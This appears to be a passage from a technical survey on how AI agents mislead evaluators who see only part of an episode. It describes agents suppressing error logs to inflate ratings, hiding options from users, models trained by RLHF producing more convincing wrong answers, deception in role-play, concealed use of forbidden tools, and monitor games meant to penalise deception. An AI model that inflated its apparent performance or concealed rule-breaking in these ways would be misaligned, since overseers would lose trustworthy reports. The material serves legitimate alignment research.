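If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. If an optimal assistant does interfere, we can replace each interfering action with the more informative one. The human can then add noise to the new observation to simulate the old one and act exactly as before, so the pair earns the same reward.

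The argument fails when the assistant has private information. In another example, a human asks for a list of CUDA versions available to install, and only the assistant can see which ones work with the rest of the software. The assistant cannot send messages, but it can remove entries from the list. If two of the five versions are compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with a list of only the compatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair in this game involves interfering actions.

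This does not contradict the classic result in decision theory that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because a human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns something from the shorter list that they could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares the assistant's whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. The second definition is broad enough that an assistant that knows a door is locked and does not try it can count as interfering, because trying it would have shown the human that it is locked.

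Interference can also help the assistant find out what the human wants. Suppose a human chooses between two computers on a cluster, and the assistant will later choose one for them. The human's preference about whether a computer is optimised for graphics chips is worth 10 in the later choice, and their preference between processor brands is worth 1 now. If neither computer on offer is optimised for graphics chips, the human's choice reveals only which brand they like. If the assistant makes one of them look optimised for graphics chips, it learns the more important preference. If each preference is equally likely at the start, this loses 0.5 on average in the first choice and gains 5 in the later one.

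The human here chooses whatever looks best at the time. They could instead use the choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer whenever they prefer graphics machines. The assistant would then not need to interfere, but Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. If both players can message each other freely, the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere.

### The smallest example

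The third reason for interference is human error, and it applies even when neither player has private information. A human must run a command with one of two flags. One flag is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the manual, they compare 0 with 1 half the time and 0 with 7 the other half. With the summary, they always compare 0 with an expected value of 4.

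| Document shown | Wrong flag when the better one is worth 1 | Wrong flag when the better one is worth 7 | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 26.9% | 0.09% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.928 |

A perfect chooser would get 4 on average with either document. The human gets 0.138 less than that with the manual, almost all of it lost when they learn that little is at stake and choose carelessly. With the summary, they get 0.072 less. The human therefore does better with the summary, which withholds the size of the difference, but only when β is above about 0.77. A less reliable human benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high.

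The effect comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include this. Someone who knows which flag is better might choose it however small the difference, and the summary would then have no advantage.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to see how private information and human error affect how many products an assistant should hide. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one attribute, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses. When the assistant had no private information, each hidden product lowered the average payoff. With more private information, the best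 number of products to hide rose but stayed below the maximum the rules allowed.

The extreme cases can be worked out by hand for an assistant that sees two products' attributes. If the human chooses at random, the average payoff is 1 when the assistant hides nothing and 1.21 when it hides all but one product, so the assistant should in effect choose for them. If the human always picks the product that looks best, the average payoff is 1.33 when the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 when it hides one product and 1.21 when it hides four.

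### Hiding as evidence of bad incentives

The assistant that filters the list and the agent that suppresses errors both remove lines that the human could have read. Filtering the list leads to a better installation, but suppressing errors is deceptive inflation because it makes the human overrate a failure. Hiding information is therefore not enough to show that an agent's incentives are misaligned. One also needs to know whether the hiding raised or lowered the true return.

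Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that, for example, things the human considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They prove this by including the assistant's actions and observations in an enlarged state and applying ordinary Bayesian updating. An accurate prior over possible policies would also be enough for calibration. Real users have neither this prior nor knowledge of the policy, and an assistant that filters a list for someone who does not know about the filter can leave them with a false belief about which versions exist.

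A more serious objection is that an assistant that can filter a list can usually also write a sentence. Emmons and colleagues themselves prove that if the assistant can send free messages, some optimal pair of policies includes no interfering actions. The assistant could show every version and mark the ones that work. Since a well-meaning assistant doesn't need to hide versions without explanation and a misaligned one can benefit from doing so, users have good reason to distrust unexplained hiding.

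Emmons and colleagues reply that messages take time and effort to read and that people sometimes misunderstand them. This is convincing for long documents but less so for the list. A note that the assistant left out three incompatible versions takes almost no time to read and lets the human ask to see them. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could disclose interference and let users override it. When a short notice would have been enough, leaving it out is some evidence of bad incentives.

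### A game with a monitor

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, study an agent whose reward depends on how its work looks. They let observations depend on the whole episode, including the agent's actions. They define a policy's evaluation error as its observed value minus its true value, J_obs − J, which equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If training maximizes J_obs and selects a policy with lower J than the best policy, the selected policy's evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the difference in J.

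Li and colleagues call such a gap a deceptive advantage, but overjustification can also cause it. In the driver example at p = 0.1 and p_hide = 0.9, the gap arises entirely because the evaluator underrates the honest stop.

The game adds a monitor and a verifier, and proceeds as follows.

1. The agent completes an episode, and the evaluator rates the part they see.
2. The monitor, a second language model, reads the whole episode and either describes a deception or reports that there is none.
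3. The verifier, a fixed model, scores the monitor's claim. A correct accusation scores c, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and anything else scores −c.
4. The monitor's payoff is this score. The agent's payoff is the evaluator's rating minus λ times the score.

The evaluator's view and rating rule stay the same, and only the monitor's critique and the weight λ can change. In an equilibrium, the monitor gives the highest-scoring critique of every possible episode, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest payoff given that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, no equilibrium involves deception if some truly optimal policy is honest and every deceptive policy's average penalty exceeds its advantage in evaluation error.

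In the driver example with p and p_hide at 0.5 and r = 1, the suppressed attempt hides a failure in half its episodes, and its evaluation error is 1.5 higher than that of the open attempt. With c = 1, its average penalty is 0.5λ. The theorem's condition therefore requires λ above 3, although any λ above 2 makes the open attempt more attractive (4.5 − 0.5λ against 3.5). At p = 0.1 and p_hide = 0.9, the penalty does not help, and the equilibrium is honest but not optimal. The open attempt hides nothing, so the agent still prefers it to the honest stop and still loses 3.5 per episode.

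A real verifier makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest error in its average score for any possible critique. A perfect verifier always scores a correct critique at least c higher than an incorrect one, so if ε is below c/2, a correct critique still scores higher on average. The monitor then still does best by being accurate, and a somewhat stronger condition on the penalty again rules out deception.

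### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained three small language models in three settings. In the role-play, the agent has private notes about its own past wrongdoing, and a user asks what went wrong. In the search task it answers questions, and in the shopping task it buys products. Both tasks include tools that make the work easier but that the instructions forbid. For each model, the table compares the game with the best alternative method, or with the untrained model if that did better.

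| Model | Deceptive answers in the role-play | Search: correct without the forbidden tool | Shopping: success without the forbidden tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% → 6.3% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% → 9.4% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 15.6% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% → 7.2% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

The average gains are 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 percentage points. The gain in shopping comes mostly from the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B it is only 5.4 points, and the two figures being compared each have a margin of about 7. With fixed monitors, deception in the role-play and forbidden tool use sometimes fell early in training and then rose sharply, which supports training the monitor along with the agent. A weaker 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well for Qwen3-8B, with 5.6% deceptive answers in the role-play.

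Ordinary training on the search task led all three models to use the forbidden tool in at least 99.7% of episodes, but they concealed this in only 5% to 15%. The search and shopping results therefore mainly show rule-breaking that a reward based on the final answer fails to punish. The role-play is closer to deceptive inflation. Its reward model had access to the agent's private notes but still gave good scores to deceptive answers, so the problem was poor scoring rather than missing evidence. Honesty also had a downside in this setting. Qwen3-8B scored 2.41 with the reward model after the game and 3.48 after training that mixed in general safety data.

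Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged which role-play answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples. The verifier for the main experiments rejected about 9% of valid critiques and approved about 2% of invalid ones. From the 9% rate, Li and colleagues estimate ε at 0.18c, well below the limit of c/2. But the theorem's ε is the worst error on any possible critique, so an average error rate cannot show that ε is small. When they removed the check that a critique quotes the episode accurately, the verifier approved half of the invalid critiques, and the agent never answered a search question correctly without the forbidden tool.

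The method also depends on giving the monitor the whole episode. In the driver example, a transcript of the agent's commands would show that it discarded the error messages but not whether the installation failed, so someone would still have to check the computer. The monitor has instructions to look for misleading omissions, with no exception for ones that help the user, so it might flag an assistant that silently removed incompatible versions from a list. The assistant could avoid the penalty by adding a line about what it left out.

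## Measuring the two errors in a real training run

A developer can test the theory on a real system by rating the same outputs twice, once as in training and once with more information. The differences between the ratings give estimates of the overestimation error E+ and the underestimation error E−.

### Rating the same outputs twice

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of tasks. Collect outputs on them from the model before training, the model after training and, if one exists, a reference policy.
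2. Have evaluators rate every output under the conditions that training uses, with the same logs, instructions and time limit. Don't tell them which model produced it.
3. Have other people rate the same outputs after a fuller check. In the driver example, they would log in to the computer and test whether CUDA works.
4. Subtract the fuller rating from the ordinary one. E+ is the average of the positive differences, counting all other outputs as zero. E− is the average size of the negative differences, counted the same way.
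5. Compare E+, E− and both average ratings across the models.

Comparisons between outputs are not enough to measure the two errors, because they determine returns only up to a constant and both errors depend on that constant. In the driver example, the learned rewards reproduced the observation return plus 3. A developer who subtracted the true returns from the learned ones would find an E+ of 3 for the open CUDA attempt, which the evaluator rates correctly. The two ratings therefore need a scale with a fixed meaning. The fuller rating should also account for drawbacks such as the time it takes to read a verbose log, or overjustification will not show up as a loss.

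The simplest scale is "correct" or "incorrect". E+ is then the share of outputs that evaluators approve although they are wrong, and E− is the share they reject although they are right. The evaluators' error rate is E+ + E−, and approval minus correctness is E+ − E−. Solving for the two errors gives

E+ = (error rate + approval − correctness) / 2

E− = (error rate − approval + correctness) / 2

so anyone can calculate both from three averages that studies often publish.

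### An average gap of zero

The following numbers are invented. A coding agent produces 100 outputs after training, and both ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Outputs after training | Number | Ordinary rating | Fuller rating | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean log, but the program fails | 40 | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Program works, but the log is terse | 40 | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Rated correctly | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

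Both average ratings are 6.0, so the average gap is zero, but E+ and E− are both 2.0. Suppose that each of the first two groups had only 10 outputs before training, and the other 80 outputs were correctly rated 5.5. Both averages were 5.6 before training, and both errors were 0.5. A developer who looked only at the averages would see an improvement of 0.4, which is real and which the evaluators measured exactly. But the evaluators now prefer a failing program to a working one in 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs of outputs, and the next round of training would learn from those choices.

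### Noise in the fuller check

Suppose the fuller check is right on average but has a random error each time. If the evaluator rates an output correctly, the check will sometimes be lower than the rating, which adds to E+, and sometimes higher, which adds to E−. The random errors cancel in the difference between E+ and E−, but each estimate is too high.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, an output whose true gap is d adds on average

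d × Φ(d/s) + s × φ(d/s)

to the estimate of E+, where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. When d is 0, this comes to about 0.4s. When d is large compared with s, it is almost exactly d. Noise therefore does most damage on outputs that the evaluator gets right.

With s = 2, the invented example gives these estimates of E+. Those of E− are the same, because the example is symmetrical.

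| | True E+ | One check | Average of four checks | Two checks with separate jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| After training | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08 | 1.98 |

With one check per output, E+ appears to rise by 1.02 when it really rises by 1.5. Subtracting the figure before training from the figure after doesn't remove the problem, because more of the model's outputs were correctly rated before training.

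Averaging k independent checks divides the noise by √k, so four checks halve the inflation for correctly rated outputs. The last column uses one check to decide whether the evaluator overrated an output and a second to measure by how much, so the noise in the measured amount cancels out over many outputs. Some outputs are still put in the wrong group, which makes this estimate slightly too low on average, while the ordinary estimate is too high. Apart from sampling error, the true value is between the two. Random errors in the evaluators' own ratings also inflate the estimates, so each output needs more than one ordinary rating.

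Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. A set of tests that misses a bug will miss it every time, and a second person who reads the same misleading log may draw the same wrong conclusion.

### Using the model before training as the reference

When the optimal policy is unknown, the model before training can serve as the reference policy instead. Lang and colleagues loosely describe a reference policy as the one that would have existed without some intervention, which here is training. The gain in apparent value is then the gain in J, plus the rise in E+, minus the rise in E−.

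A trained model can show deceptive inflation relative to the earlier model and still be truly better, as in the invented example. Finding neither failure is weak evidence that the trained model behaves well. If a driver agent with p = 0.1 tries CUDA openly both before and after training, the comparison shows neither failure, although it would be better for the agent to stop trying.

A clumsy earlier model creates another problem because its failures are easy to spot. E+ therefore starts low, and almost any training that makes the model more fluent might raise it. A developer can check for this by training another copy of the earlier model on the fuller ratings. If E+ rises much more under the ordinary ratings than under the fuller ones, fluency alone does not explain the rise.

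### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) carried out something close to this procedure on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the programming task, a program counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem, and each problem has 34 tests on average.

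The researchers first trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate good examples, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

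In the main study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They rated outputs on 250 questions per dataset from the models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had produced each one. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

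| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs | Implied change in E+ (points) | Implied change in E− (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8 | −1 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +11 | +5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14 | 0 |

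The last two columns come from the formulas above, not from the paper. They treat the change in correctness as zero because Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely rose. A true rise of 2 points would lower each E+ figure by 1 and raise each E− figure by 1.

Relative to the model before reinforcement learning, all three runs fit deceptive inflation, because E+ and approval both rose. The runs show no clear sign of overjustification. E− fell by 1 point, which is well within sampling error, since a share measured on 250 questions is typically off by about 3 points. An answer of "not sure" also counted as a rejection, so some of E− reflects doubt rather than a wrong belief.

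The "approval of wrong outputs" column covers only questions that both models got wrong. The reading task had only one wrong answer per question, so both models chose it and only their arguments differed. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that had fewer helper functions and was harder to follow, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

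Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), and 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on its outputs.

As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before, so the imperfect reward probably caused most of the original effect. In the reading task, the models trained on correctness gave unconvincing arguments, and the evaluators often chose "not sure". An agent trained on approval could gain from correcting this kind of underestimation even if doing so made its answers less useful.

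### What a rerun found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the training for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, these models could not determine whether the answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

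Using the general reward model, the three researchers reproduced the original training result: the reward rose but accuracy did not. Each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

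When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. Deceptive inflation does not require accuracy to fall.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how far E+ would rise in the corrected setting. They also did not rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens (word pieces), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

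Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges often cannot check a long source. The critics object that the paper never mentions this limit. In the theory's terms, the evaluator was the reward model, which could not see the passage, so training could reward only the argument. The reading experiment therefore fits the prediction for a severe case of partial observation, but its numbers are a poor guide to training where the reward model can see the source. The programming result is more informative, because a reward based on a few simple tests resembles what people check in practice.

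The rerun is also close to an experiment that varies what the evaluator sees, but it changed what the model saw of the passage too. A cleaner version would give the model the full passage in both runs and hide it from the reward model in only one. Measuring human ratings and correctness before and after each run would then show how the evaluator's view affects E+ and E−.

### Length as a possible sign of overjustification

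Detailed answers can show that work was done but take longer to read, so growing length may be a sign of overjustification. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers nearly tripled in length during one training run, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, as they satisfied more of the items that graders looked for. Longer answers did no better on the items that penalise unwanted content, and they contained more claims that could be wrong. These are correlations, and the paper does not claim that the scoring rule caused the growth.

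*How2Everything* (2026) varied the reward instead. It trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without an extra reward for keeping to the length of a reference answer. In preliminary runs without the extra reward, the answers of two Qwen3 models grew to 1.34 and 1.53 times the reference length, and their scores rose from 43.5 to 54.4 and from 48.6 to 67.0. The judge gave the longer answers higher scores, but this does not establish whether they were better.

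Other work points to a preference for length itself. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduces most of the improvement chatbots get from RLHF. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes reward models that score individual reasoning steps and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) says it is plausible that training rewards cause verbose code, but notes that the work on these rewards did not study code quality directly.

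None of these studies measures E−, and answers can grow longer for different reasons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and finance questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, but it could not separate useful detail from padding. One way to separate them is to have an editor shorten each long answer without changing its conclusion, then rate both versions twice. The table uses invented ratings, with 1 for a correct answer and a loss of 0.1 to the reader for the extra length.

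| Answer | True value, short → long | Evaluator's rating, short → long | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 0.9 | E− falls from 0.4 to 0: overjustification |
| Wrong | 0 → −0.1 | 0.3 → 0.5 | E+ rises from 0.3 to 0.6: deceptive inflation |

The extra length lowers the true value by the same amount in both rows, so word count does not distinguish the two failures.

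### Many partial judgements or a few full ones

Full checks are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off for training classifiers. They trained Llama-3 8B first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones. A correct label cost $1 in an invented currency, and a cheap one cost $0.10. The table gives the best accuracy they reached by this method, averaged over three tasks.

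| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap | Share of spending on cheap labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

A developer with little money does best to buy only cheap labels, which are right often enough to improve the model. Once the model has learned what it can from them, correct labels are worth more, and a developer with enough money should buy only those. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten correct labels, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted.

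These results may not carry over to partly observed outcomes. The small model's mistakes did not come from a restricted view, and the classifier could not produce outputs that exploited them. An agent can exploit such mistakes, and a thousand judgements of the same silent log can all contain the same error. Xing similarly argues that, when attention is limited, choosing better questions cannot replace examining the answers more closely.

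One method that Mallen and Belrose tested buys correct labels for the examples on which the partly trained model is least certain. At $257, it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Using evaluators' uncertainty in the same way to choose which outputs to check fully could miss the worst hidden failures, because people tend to be sure those outputs are right. In Wen's reading task, evaluators approved wrong arguments with 100% confidence more often after the model was trained. Some of the full checks should therefore go to randomly chosen outputs that evaluators confidently approved.

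*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, to find the better of two classifiers from a fixed number of noisy labels, one should collect one label for each of many examples instead of several for each of a few. This works for a developer who only wants to know whether training raised the true value, but not for one who wants E+ and E− separately, because checking more outputs does not remove the inflation caused by noise. With s = 2, a perfect evaluator would appear to have errors of 0.8 in both directions on a hundred outputs or a million. A sensible compromise is to check most sampled outputs once and a random subset twice, and to estimate the noise from that subset.

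Cheap ratings can also reduce the number of full checks needed to estimate the true value J. A developer can rate thousands of outputs cheaply, check a few hundred of them fully, and use the relation between the two ratings to correct the average of the cheap ratings. At best, this multiplies the variance of the estimate from the full checks alone by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two ratings. Among Wen's programs, the correlation between human approval and correctness was 0.49, so even unlimited free human ratings would have saved only about a quarter of the full checks. If training makes wrong outputs more convincing, the correlation falls, so a developer would have to measure it again after each round.
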